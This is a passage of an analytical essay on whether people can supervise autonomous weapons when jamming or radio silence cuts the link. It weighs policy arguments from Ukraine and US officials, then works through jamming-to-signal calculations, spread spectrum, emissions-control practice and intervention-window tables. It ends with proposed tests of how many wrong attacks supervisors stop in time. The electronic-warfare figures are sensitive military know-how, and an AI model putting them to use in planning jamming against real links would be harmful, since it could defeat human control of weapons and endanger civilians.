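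Ireland wanted the text to require that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to mean constant human control, which is impossible in air defence, where a threat may be seconds away. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as requiring that people be able to apply a fresh judgment to the weapon whenever the law demands one. Norway accepted that a decision before activation can be enough, but not always, because the duty to take constant care can require reassessment when circumstances change. On that reading, a commander who expects jamming may launch only if the attack is unlikely to need reassessing.

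The natural reply is to tighten the limits until the judgment made before launch covers everything the weapon might do. Commanders can shorten the flight, shrink the area or remove lorries from the target list, and they can loosen one limit if they tighten another. The ICRC supports the same principle in the draft text, which prohibits using an autonomous weapon when its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

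That answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to decide how tight the limits should be. The ICRC told delegates that the draft measures set no maximum area or time, so the decision falls to the force planning the attack. Delegates also couldn't agree on whether to mention a cap on the number of engagements. Norway favoured making weapons stop after a set number until someone reauthorised them. This rule would still work under jamming, because a weapon that received no reauthorisation would stay stopped. Turkey thought a fixed number impractical for operations with many platforms, and Italy feared that a cap would lead to more weapons.

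Tight limits also make a weapon less useful militarily. A munition that may search only one crossroads for ten minutes is little use against missile launchers that move every hour, which are among the targets that make autonomy attractive. Limits also cannot correct a judgment that was wrong at the start, for example because the footage of the crossroads was a day old.

The judgment can also be hasty. The Lieber Institute warns that "appropriate" human judgment can become a formality, and cites Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza, where operators reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Those operators were approving individual targets. A commander who approves a whole search area in the same time could make more mistakes, and nobody can correct them if the link then fails.

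## The view that lost links call for wider autonomy

Supporters of the third view want weapons to do more on their own when contact fails, and shorter reviews before those weapons reach the troops. They accept that a commander should judge the target and the area before launch. They argue that caution also leads to deaths, because soldiers fight without a weapon while officials are still checking it.

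The best-known advocate is Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for the first half of 2026. In *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile, Kramer quotes him calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and predicting that countries that have them "will be protected". Some Ukrainian generals thought these ideas naive. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in the summer. *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, connects the dismissal to an unsettled argument over how Ukraine should fight.

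The American version of this argument is more general. In January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The strategy covers AI across the whole department and does not mention jamming, the directive on autonomous weapons, or what a weapon should do after losing contact.

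Companies that sell autonomous drones stand to profit if this view prevails. Ukraine's digital ministry counts more than 100 firms developing drones with machine vision, according to Resilience Media. The Ukrainian government also has a stake, since it lets allied companies train AI on its library of over 5 million annotated combat videos and gets the resulting models in return. Fedorov has said that if he worked in the private sector, he would choose a firm working on a promising new weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets. Opponents of this view have financial interests too, and Fedorov blames his dismissal partly on lobbyists for defence contractors, particularly suppliers of artillery shells.

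### Jamming punishes dependence on a link

If a weapon needs a radio link to attack, a jammer can stop it as an air-defence missile would, at a fraction of the cost. Ukrainian forces have dealt with jamming daily for years, so their solutions are better evidence of what weapons need to work despite it than any argument from principle.

One solution is "pixel lock". The operator still chooses the target on the video feed, but the software stores how that patch of the image looks and steers the drone towards it even if the feed drops out. The link often fails in the last part of the dive, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers, so a few seconds of terminal guidance can save the attack.

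Another is fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. At short range, then, a force under heavy jamming can keep a person in the loop for most of its drone attacks.

The case for letting the weapon search is much stronger at long range, beyond the reach of a cable. Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine has used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, but has not mass-produced it (Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Targets worth such a flight are mostly equipment, such as launchers and radars. Foot soldiers are mostly near the front, within reach of drones that a person can steer. Jamming is therefore a weak argument for weapons that hunt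 for people, although Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tried such weapons in 2024.

### Operators are scarce, and the enemy hunts them

Russia's Rubicon drone unit specialises in finding Ukrainian drone crews, partly by tracing their radio signals. According to an analyst cited by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. The figure covers only one location, so it shows how high losses can get rather than what is typical.

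Ukraine struggles to replace such losses. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that front-line units are at 50–60% of their authorised strength and that evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. A drone that needed no link would let its crew launch it and leave without transmitting.

But a crew can also get out of danger by operating the weapon from farther away. Ukrainian operators can now fly interceptor drones from cities such as Kyiv and Lviv, and have shot down targets "at distances of hundreds and thousands of kilometers", according to Fedorov in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones*. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days under remote control, and soldiers reloaded them every 48 hours. The plan Fedorov described in 2025 in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*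 put remote operation first and autonomy later.

Remote control needs a link, so where the enemy can jam that link, the survival argument depends on the argument about jamming. Where the link holds, the danger to operators is a reason to move them farther from the front, but it does not affect who should choose the target.

The shortage of people is a separate problem from lost links. CSIS counts three to six people behind one drone strike, and only the commander decides whether to attack. Software that took over the flying would free scarce people and leave that decision with the commander. Removing the commander as well would free one more person per strike but weaken oversight much more.

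### Massed attacks outrun human reaction

Russia launched roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's count, or about 170 a day. If a defender must approve every shot, some drones will get through before anyone can approve firing at them. The Cipher Brief argues that in a saturation attack, more people could die under this requirement than with a supervised system that fires by itself under preset rules. It gives the example of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can attack incoming drones without a person approving each intercept.

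The time a defender has depends on the threat. A jet-powered Shahed flying at 600 km/h covers 20 km in two minutes, which is enough time for a person to approve a shot at one drone but perhaps not at ten. A soldier who spots a small attack drone 300 metres away, approaching at 100 km/h, has about 11 seconds before it arrives. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a Ukrainian battalion's robotics unit, told Janes that his troops want a mobile defence with autonomy against such drones.

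This is the best argument for letting a weapon fire without approval, but it applies only to a narrow set of cases. The targets are unmanned and already attacking, and waiting clearly risks letting them through. The main dangers are falling wreckage and a friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for a drone. Even here, Ukraine doesn't always give up human selection of targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* describes another interceptor that automates 95% of the process, but its operator still picks the target and orders the strike.

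The need for speed is a weaker argument for autonomy in attacks on ground targets. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. That would overwhelm one analyst, but ten on duty at a time would have about eight minutes to review each asset. An attacker can also usually let a target go and find another, which the defenders of a city under attack can't do. Missile launchers that move after firing are an exception. The Cipher Brief similarly recommends supervised autonomy for urgent defence and human approval for slower, weightier decisions.

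### A rival may accept the risk first

Hegseth writes in the AI strategy that "speed wins" because military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine. Zelensky has warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). If autonomous weapons do work better under jamming, the side that refuses them will lose battles it might have won.

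This argument holds only if the weapons work, though, and rushing them into use makes that less likely. An analyst quoted by Good Morning America thinks the United States is ahead in military AI performance, but that Russia introduces AI faster because it cares much less about civilian casualties and friendly fire. If so, Russia's speed comes partly from tolerating mistakes, and a country that copied its approach would make such mistakes too.

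A race for autonomy also does not determine where forces should learn to use it. CSIS wants US forces to experiment with autonomy now, but in their own training and exercises, and to study systematically where it fails. That is a good answer to Russia's head start, and it requires more testing. Fedorov's comparison with nuclear weapons adds little to the argument. A few nuclear weapons can deter because each could destroy a city, whereas cheap drones matter in large numbers and rivals can copy them. Fedorov himself expects autonomous drones to end up fighting each other.

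### Machines may err less than exhausted people

People who have slept badly for months misread images, and fear makes them shoot early. Software doesn't tire or panic. If it identified tanks more reliably than an exhausted operator, insisting that the operator decide would mean accepting more wrongful deaths for the sake of a principle. Fedorov says of AI in weapons that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides add that for now the AI mostly identifies equipment.

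Only tests that compare a particular weapon with people in similar conditions can show whether it makes fewer mistakes, and those tests would have to include enemy decoys. The need for such testing makes this argument hard to reconcile with the demand for shorter reviews.

The number of wrongful strikes also depends on how many attacks are made, not just on the error rate. If tired operators wrongly strike 4 targets in 100 and a machine wrongly strikes 2, the machine is better for the same number of attacks. But if its owners use it for five times as many attacks, the number of wrongful strikes rises from 4 to 10.

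Some errors come from bad data rather than fatigue or software. Early in this year's war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An autonomous weapon loaded with the same list could have hit the same school, and without a link nobody could have sent it a correction.

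### The burden of proof, testing and approval

People who rely on judgment before launch and people who want wider autonomy can both approve of a weapon that attacks out of contact, but they disagree about who has to make the case. The first group requires those who want to field the weapon to show beforehand that it stays within its limits, while the second would put more of the burden on those who want to delay it.

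In September, Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in approving defences against drones as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected memo in November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Safety and legal reviews continue, but the memos, as Vincent describes them, don't require a similar record of approvals given too soon. That may be sensible for protecting a base from drones, where the harm from inaction is visible. It would be a poor rule for a munition that searches a district for vehicles, because a hasty approval may harm civilians who had no say in it.

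The January strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The weapons directive is departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive its requirements, although Hegseth doesn't say so. He also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of public release. If weapons came to depend on such models, each update could make earlier test results unreliable.

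Authority to approve weapons could also shift. Most new autonomous weapons now need review by senior officials. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, to speed the military's adoption of drones. Its planners wrote in a memo that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo doesn't assign weapons review to the new command, but if the command were given that job, the people responsible for fielding drones quickly would also decide whether the drones were ready.

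Little public evidence shows that the reviews cause the delay. When the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023, advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that its new flowchart and working group would help developers, and that it imposed no major new limits. The Pentagon won't discuss reviews of particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), so outsiders can't tell how long any of them took. A congressional watchdog found this autumn that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). CSIS, which wants faster progress, mostly blames top-down programmes and incompatible software.

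### Senator Gallego's objections

The main objection in Congress is that hasty fielding would hurt the United States and its allies. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and kill allied troops or civilians in countries that host US forces. A host might then close its bases or airspace to those forces. That would give enemies a motive to cause such an incident on purpose, by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

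Lost links make both dangers worse. Operators can't update a weapon that is out of contact if friendly troops move into its search area after launch. An enemy who controls the jamming can also choose when and where the weapon is unsupervised, and put a decoy next to an allied village then. The letter offers no evidence that any enemy plans this, but it asks whether the department has assessed the possibility and what protections the department has against friendly fire and harm to civilians.

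The point about access also shows why Ukraine's case doesn't transfer easily to the United States. Ukraine is fighting an invader mostly on its own territory, where its government can decide what risks to take. American forces usually fight from and over other people's countries. Losing a base after a bad strike could harm them more than spending a few extra months on testing.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. In mid-June his office was still waiting, and an unnamed defence official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official said this had always been the position under the directive, but the directive contains no such requirement. The official did not address friendly fire, allied access or enemy manipulation in the statement. No answers to Gallego appear to be public as of early December. Horowitz was less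 worried than Gallego about a rewrite because he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work, but he still thought Congress should write human judgment over the use of force into law.

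## What a supervisor can see and stop under jamming or radio silence

On the kind of link a force can expect under jamming or radio silence, a supervisor can often stop an attack that takes half an hour to develop, so the dispute over a live veto still matters. A supervisor will almost never stop an attack that takes 20 seconds. For attacks between these extremes, the outcome depends mostly on which direction of the link still works and how much data it can carry.

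### Jamming and silence break different halves of the link

Suppose a navy sends an armed uncrewed boat to watch a strait and orders it to stay silent. The boat sends no position, pictures or warnings, because an enemy could trace any transmission. A supervisor ashore can still order it to stop, because its receiver can stay on and listening reveals almost nothing to the enemy.

This receive-only abort works well when the supervisor learns something from another source, such as that a ceasefire has begun or that a patrol aircraft has found the supposed warship to be a tanker. It is nearly useless against the boat's own mistakes, because the supervisor can't tell that the boat is about to attack a ferry. The boat also can't acknowledge an abort order without transmitting, so the supervisor doesn't learn whether it arrived.

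Jamming close to the boat has the opposite effect. The boat's signals still reach the shore, so the supervisor may watch it turn towards the ferry but can't tell it to stop. The boat can still report that it has stopped receiving commands, so the supervisor knows the veto no longer works. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, ranks this one-way state as the jammer's second-best result, after blocking signals in both directions.

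Jamming isn't always obvious to the people it affects. The US Army's *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), a manual on electronic warfare techniques, describes "subtle" jamming, in which a radio seems normal to its operator but can't receive friendly signals. Operators may assume the radio is broken. This is dangerous with a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it, because its software can't distinguish a blocked abort command from the absence of one.

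Designers can avoid that confusion by making the weapon depend on a permission that expires. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes such a scheme for defending ports and naval bases against small drones. A supervisor authorises a response to one confirmed threat, and the authorisation lapses after a set time. If jamming blocks the message, the response doesn't happen. The drawback, which supporters of wider autonomy complain about, is that a jammer can then stop the weapon.

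If the supervisor's ship has to stay silent, sending an abort would risk giving away its position. A headquarters on shore could send the abort instead, since the enemy probably already knows the headquarters' location. The headquarters would need its own copy of the boat's video, because the silent ship can't pass on what its crew has seen. If the boat and the ship are both silent, no information passes between them until one transmits.

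### How much jamming a link can take

Engineers compare the strength of the jamming with the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver. In open space, where nothing blocks or reflects either signal, the jamming-to-signal ratio is

J/S = (PjGj / PtGt) × (dt/dj)²

Pj is the jammer's power, and Gj is its antenna gain, meaning how strongly the antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver. Pt and Gt are the same quantities for the friendly transmitter. dt and dj are the distances from the receiver to the friendly transmitter and to the jammer. This short formula assumes the receiver's antenna picks up both signals equally well. A fuller version in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* includes the receiving antenna's gain in each direction.

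Say the supervisor is 20 km from the boat, the jammer is 5 km from it, and both transmit with the same power and gain. The boat receives (20/5)², or 16, times as much power from the jammer as from the supervisor, a difference of 12 decibels (dB), because the jammer is a quarter of the distance away.

The downlink is much harder to jam. If the jammer is on the far side of the boat, it is 25 km from the supervisor, and the ratio of jamming to signal at the supervisor's receiver is (20/25)², or 0.64. The same jammer is therefore 25 times more effective against the uplink. But if the boat's transmitter had only a tenth of the jammer's power, its signal would arrive about one-sixth as strong as the jamming, and the supervisor might lose the picture as well.

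Signals close to the ground fade faster because the reflection from the surface partly cancels the direct signal. Warrington uses a model in which strength falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. The 20 km link then has a ratio of 256, or 24 dB, if the antenna heights are also equal. An operator on a hill or a relay in the air can avoid much of this loss, but a ground vehicle controlled from a distant trench can't.

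Warrington's example shows how sensitive the result is to small movements. A receiving radio is 4 km from a jammer and 3 km from a friendly radio, and the jamming is 3 dB stronger than the friendly signal. The friendly radio has to move to within 2.5 km of the receiver to match the jammer. If the jammer comes 1 km closer, the friendly radio has to be within 1.9 km. A supervisor who could send a usable abort command at the start of a mission can therefore lose that ability if a lorry carrying a jammer drives closer.

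### What the remedies buy and cost

Some messages can get through even when the jamming is 16 times stronger than the signal. With spread spectrum, the transmitter spreads a signal over a much wider band than the message needs, or hops between frequencies in a pattern known only to it and the receiver. The receiver reverses the process, which strengthens the message relative to the jamming by roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. A stop command sent at 10,000 bits per second over a 10 MHz band gains a factor of about 1,000, which makes it about 60 times stronger than the jamming. Video at 2 million bits per second gains only a factor of five over the same band, so the jamming is still about three times stronger.

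That difference helps when the jammer is near the weapon, because only the short message has to get through the noise. A well-designed stop command can get through jamming that would ruin a video feed. But the enemy can respond with more power. A jammer 100 times stronger would raise the ratio to 1,600 and block the stop command too. Spreading the signal also uses bandwidth that other units need.

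Directional antennas send more of the power towards the receiver and pick up less noise from the sides. They also make a transmitter harder to find because, according to the US Army manual, an enemy would have to be in the path of the beam to detect it. The sender needs to know where the receiver is, and the antenna has to stay pointed, which is hard on a small boat in a swell. Directional antennas help little if the jammer lies in the same direction as the supervisor.

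A relay shortens the distance the signal has to cover. A relay aircraft 5 km from the boat in the example, transmitting at the same power, would cut the jamming ratio from 16 down to 1. But transmitting reveals the relay's position, and losing the relay may end supervision of every weapon it serves.

Direction finders also cannot trace a signal sent by cable. A cable limits how far a weapon can go from its operator, so it is often more useful for connecting the supervisor to a distant antenna. *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* (McGovern, 2025) advises US Army units to put a command post's antennas more than a kilometre away if they can, so that an enemy who traces the signal finds an antenna and not the staff. A supervisor in such a post could send an abort at much lower risk.

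The weapon stores what it has to report, compresses it and sends it in a burst of a second or two, which gives direction finders less time to locate it. Between bursts, the supervisor has only old information. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Network Optional Warfare* suggests using optical links sparingly during radio silence. These links are hard to intercept, but fog or a hill can block them.

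Some remedies for jamming make hiding harder. The Army manual tells operators to transmit at the lowest power that works, so that the enemy can't find them, and to raise the power when the enemy jams them. A supervisor who faces both threats can't follow both instructions.

### How navies and armies ration their transmissions

Forces usually choose among several levels of radio silence. A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares emissions control to a dimmer switch. At the strictest setting, a fleet switches off everything, including its radars and satellite links, and depends on lookouts, signal lamps and one-way messages from shore. A looser setting allows only the kinds of radar and radio that merchant ships use, so that a warship blends in with civilian traffic. A commander can also let one ship use its radar and share the results while the others stay quiet.

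That last role suits an uncrewed ship, which can transmit on behalf of crewed ships that "maintain electromagnetic silence until the opportunity to fire presents itself". This reverses the problem of the silent boat, because the uncrewed ship's reports arrive freely but its supervisors hesitate to reply.

Submarines may transmit only at set times, called communication windows, and the article recommends the same for surface ships. Armies also restrict transmissions. The US Army manual has five levels of emissions control and treats the middle one, amber, as the normal condition. McGovern suggests switching on some transmitters only during reporting windows and varying the times so that the enemy can't learn the pattern. The Field Artillery Association's *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable* recommends that officers plan how long a unit can transmit before it has to move.

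McGovern acknowledges that stricter levels of radio silence leave leaders less able to control manoeuvre, send guidance or get frequent updates. Strict silence also conflicts with the Army's tracking system, which transmits continuously and helps prevent units from firing on their own side. McGovern therefore thinks strict silence is better suited to defence and logistics, where decisions come less often, than to a combined attack. By the same reasoning, it is poorly suited to weapons that might have to tell friend from foe in the middle of an attack.

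Radio silence can work very well when people have rehearsed the plan. In a 1988 exercise in Germany, the US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 km in 42 hours under "radio listening silence", in which units receive but don't send. The division had practised the move and posted military police and staff officers along the route to sort out problems, whereas an uncrewed boat at sea has nobody along its route to do so.

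A supervisor also needs to know whether a silence is planned. Old US Navy training material on the TPUB website told ships to warn the shore station before a scheduled silence, if possible. Without a warning, a supervisor can't tell whether a silent boat is obeying orders, being jammed or has sunk. Silence may also hide less than its users hope. The Cove's *If you emit, you die* argues, in an Australian Army context, that command posts have other signatures that an enemy can detect.

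### A boat that reports every 15 minutes

Suppose the armed boat in the strait may transmit once every 15 minutes. At noon it reports a ship's position and the software's label for it, "patrol vessel, hostile". The ship is travelling at 20 knots. By the next report it could have moved up to 9.3 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres. A merchant ship on a steady course will be easy enough to find again, but a warship that has noticed the boat probably won't be. Another ship may also have entered the circle by then.

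The supervisor would like a picture to check the label. A 100-kilobyte image contains 800,000 bits, so a slow, robust link carrying 2,400 bits per second needs over five and a half minutes of continuous transmission to send it, which is too long for a short burst. The ship moves another 3.4 km in that time. The position and label fit into about 100 bytes, which take a third of a second to send. There is therefore pressure to send the software's conclusion without the image, which leaves the supervisor no independent way to check it.

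If an engagement lasts 20 seconds and the boat makes one scheduled contact every 900 seconds, the chance that a contact falls within the engagement is 20 divided by 900, or about 2%. Irregular timing doesn't improve the odds if the average gap stays the same. If the supervisor takes ten seconds to decide, only a contact in the first ten seconds is useful, which halves the chance to about 1%. To guarantee a contact during every such engagement, the boat would have to transmit at least every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day instead of 96, and it would lose most of its concealment.

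Engineers often set a time limit after which a system stops using old information. In field tests described in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025), uncrewed boats ignored a neighbour's input if no new message had arrived for two seconds. A 20-knot ship covers about 20 metres in that time. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a drone that lands on a moving vehicle. Its software predicts the vehicle's movement during short gaps in contact and calls off the landing when the information gets too old. The boat in the strait has to use information up to 15 minutes old, which is 450 times the two-second limit.

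A supervisor's screen could at least show the age of each report and draw a circle around the reported position that grows as the report ages. Rescuers do this for people lost overboard, and *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026) sets its drones' search area by how far the current may have carried the person. An icon showing only the ship's noon position would mislead the supervisor by the time the next report was due.

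Another option is for the platform to go back to where its link works. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the US Army, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a jammed drone that carries on to search areas set before launch. If it finds something on its target list, it flies back towards its operator until it can report the location. This keeps a person involved in the decision to fire, but if the drone has to fly 10 km at 60 km/h, the location is ten minutes old when the operator receives it. A launcher on a good road could have moved another 10 km by then.

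### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between a supervisor's learning of a coming attack and the last moment at which it can be stopped. The supervisor needs some of that time to decide, so what counts is whether anything remains afterwards:

Time left = time to impact − downlink delay − decision time − uplink delay

The supervisor's time to intervene starts when the weapon's sensors detect what the supervisor needs to see, and ends at impact, or at release if nobody can recall the weapon after that. Hepworth and colleagues say that an ability to intervene is meaningful only if the operator has time to understand the information and decide.

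Radio delays hardly matter on a good link. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a delay of about 0.1 seconds from a remote driver to a vehicle and 0.3 seconds back. The table below uses those figures for the good link and assumes the decision takes ten seconds, though it may take more or less time depending on the person and the picture.

| Attack and link | Time to impact | Downlink delay | Decision | Uplink delay | Time left |
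|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack, full video | 20 s | 0.3 s | 10 s | 0.1 s | 9.6 s |
| Fast attack, 5-kilobyte thumbnail at 2,400 bits per second | 20 s | 17 s | 10 s | Under 1 s | None; about 7 s too late |
| Slow attack, reports every 15 minutes, boat always listening | 30 min | Up to 20 min 33 s | 10 s | Under 1 s | At least 9 min |
| Slow attack, reports every 15 minutes, boat listening only when it reports | 30 min | Up to 20 min 33 s | 10 s | Up to 9 min 17 s | As little as none |

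In the slow attack, the boat shadows a ship for half an hour before striking. The downlink delay is the longest possible wait for the next report plus the time to send a full image. The supervisor still has at least nine minutes to spare, enough to phone someone who knows the area. But if the boat switches its receiver on only when it reports, an abort command may not reach it until the next contact, just as the weapon hits. Listening continuously uses a little battery power and hardly makes the boat easier to detect, so a designer would need a good reason to leave it out.

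A force could also lengthen the window by having the boat break silence before it attacks. Silence matters much less once the boat opens fire than while it is hiding, because the attack will probably reveal it. Sending a 1,000-byte message announcing the target takes just over three seconds at 2,400 bits per second. The boat would then wait, perhaps half a minute, before attacking. The target might detect the message and use the warning to turn or shoot, so this works better against a slow ship than against a missile launcher about to leave. Breaking silence doesn't help if jamming blocks the supervisor's reply.

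### What reaches the supervisor

The next table shows what a supervisor would typically receive on four kinds of link. The low data rate is 2,400 bits per second, the bursts come every 15 minutes, and the last column is for a platform that transmits nothing.

| | Full video | Low data rate | Periodic bursts | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Current | Current, or seconds old | Up to 15 minutes old | An estimate from the mission plan |
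| Health (fuel, faults, weapons left) | Current | Current, or seconds old | As of the last burst | Unknown |
| Image | Continuous | One full still about every five and a half minutes, or a thumbnail in 17 seconds | A thumbnail at best, unless the burst is long | None |
| Target classification | Current, and the supervisor can check it against the picture | Current label and confidence score, with little to check them against | A label that may predate the choice of target | None |
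| Reasons for the classification | Whatever the software can give | A short code, such as which features matched | A short code, or a log after the attack | None unless someone recovers the platform |

Supervisors lose the most ability to check a target when the link drops from full video to a low data rate, even though the link still works and the screen still looks busy. At the low rate, a supervisor can still send an abort but sees only that the software has identified a rocket launcher with 94% confidence. Full video could show that the supposed launcher is carrying hay, which would be a good reason to abort.

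A poor link interferes less with checks that don't need an image. A supervisor who gets only a boat's position can still notice that it has left its permitted area or is heading for a port it should avoid. A few bytes would be enough to show that it has fired six times in an hour when the plan allowed for two. Short bursts of data can therefore help a supervisor enforce the limits set before launch, even when they carry too little information to judge each target.

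### Tests on poor links

There is little public evidence about how supervisors perform on such links, and the most informative events of 2025 were accidents. In August, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network interrupted a US Navy test and left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. Operators had also had intermittent connection problems in the weeks before the outage.

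An earlier test, in April 2025, is more relevant to supervision in war. The Navy was running several boats and flying drones together, and Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control them, even though no enemy was jamming it. A Navy safety report said reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load" and also faulted radios and a network system from other suppliers. A link that gives one supervisor good video of one boat may give much less when 20 boats share it, so a test with a single platform can make the system look better than it is.

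These incidents show how links fail, but not whether a supervisor could have caught a wrong attack. The August incident was fairly harmless because the boats stopped. The longer voyages of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of endurance and reliability, but they don't show whether a supervisor could catch a wrong attack either. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reports that its crewless ship Defiant covered another 1,000 nautical miles of open ocean on its own by the end of September 2025. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes an eight-day autonomous mission by a smaller boat.

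During an exercise in the Indian Ocean, the US Navy and the Seychelles Coast Guard launched the Lightfish, an uncrewed boat designed to cope with jammed or interrupted links. Its software can hold a course, avoid obstacles and keep watching an area until contact returns, according to BoltFlight's *U.S. Navy and Seychelles Coast Guard Launch Lightfish Unmanned Surface Vessel*. These abilities give little indication of how well anyone could supervise the boat. *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (Holloway, 2025) describes a test in which the US Sixth Fleet in Italy controlled boats in Portugal over a working link, showing that distance alone needn't prevent supervision.

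The clearest public example of a trial under deliberate electronic attack took place in South Australia in late 2023. Australia, Britain and the United States tested whether robotic vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). Nextgov's *US and allies test robotic vehicles in electronic warfare environments* (2024) reports that some of the vehicles stood in for autonomous missile launchers, and that scientists attacked their communications, cameras and navigation. The vehicles reportedly carried no weapons. The department called the trial a success but gave no figures for what operators saw or stopped.

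Better data may exist in secret. In May 2024, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) finished an early assessment of a Marine Corps boat that carries loitering munitions, and the office's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* says the full report is classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published table of link failures would help an enemy choose a jammer. But it also keeps outsiders from checking a government's claim that a weapon is under supervision.

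Civilian research is more open but covers a narrower problem. The remote-driving study that measured delays of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds also had people drive with up to half a second of added delay in the signal to the vehicle. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) ran a simulated car 30 times at each of six levels of delay, but software did the steering, so the results don't include human reactions. Delays of a fraction of a second matter a great deal for keeping a car in its lane, but we can learn little from them about a supervisor whose last picture is 12 minutes old.

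### What a decisive test would measure

Testers could settle the argument for any given platform by measuring the share of wrong attacks that a supervisor stops in time. They would set up situations that could lead to a wrong attack, such as sending a fishing boat with the outline of a patrol vessel, setting out a decoy, or having a friendly ship enter the search area after launch. They would then record when the sensors picked up the evidence, when it reached the supervisor's screen, when the supervisor ordered a stop, when the order arrived and when the weapon broke off. Those times, together with the moment the weapon would otherwise have hit, give every term in the formula for the time left.

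*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) provides a usable method from civilian robotics for measuring when supervisors intervene. The researchers recorded a simulated robot's run in advance, with failures built in, so that every participant saw the same events until they intervened. They could then compare the time of each intervention with the time of the failure. A military version would repeat the same run with full video, a low data rate, periodic bursts of data and a jammed uplink. It would also need to include many correct attacks, because otherwise a supervisor who aborted every attack would get a perfect score.

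The number of trials matters as much as their realism. If supervisors stopped all 30 planted mistakes, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. No navy will run 300 live attacks under jamming for each type of boat, so most of the trials would have to be simulations.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* argues for simulation on similar grounds. Live swarm trials are expensive, range safety restricts them, and they can't stage many of the most important cases, such as evidence that arrives just too late or a sensor that fails mid-engagement. The paper presents its simulator as a step before field trials, not a replacement for them. A few live runs against a real jammer could check whether the simulated delays and dropouts are accurate.

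The results would be most useful as a graph of the share of planted mistakes stopped against the time an attack takes, with a separate curve for each kind of link. A commander who expected only 15-minute bursts could read off the shortest attack that a supervisor can reliably stop, and treat anything faster as unsupervised from the moment of launch.

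## How well people supervise when the link works

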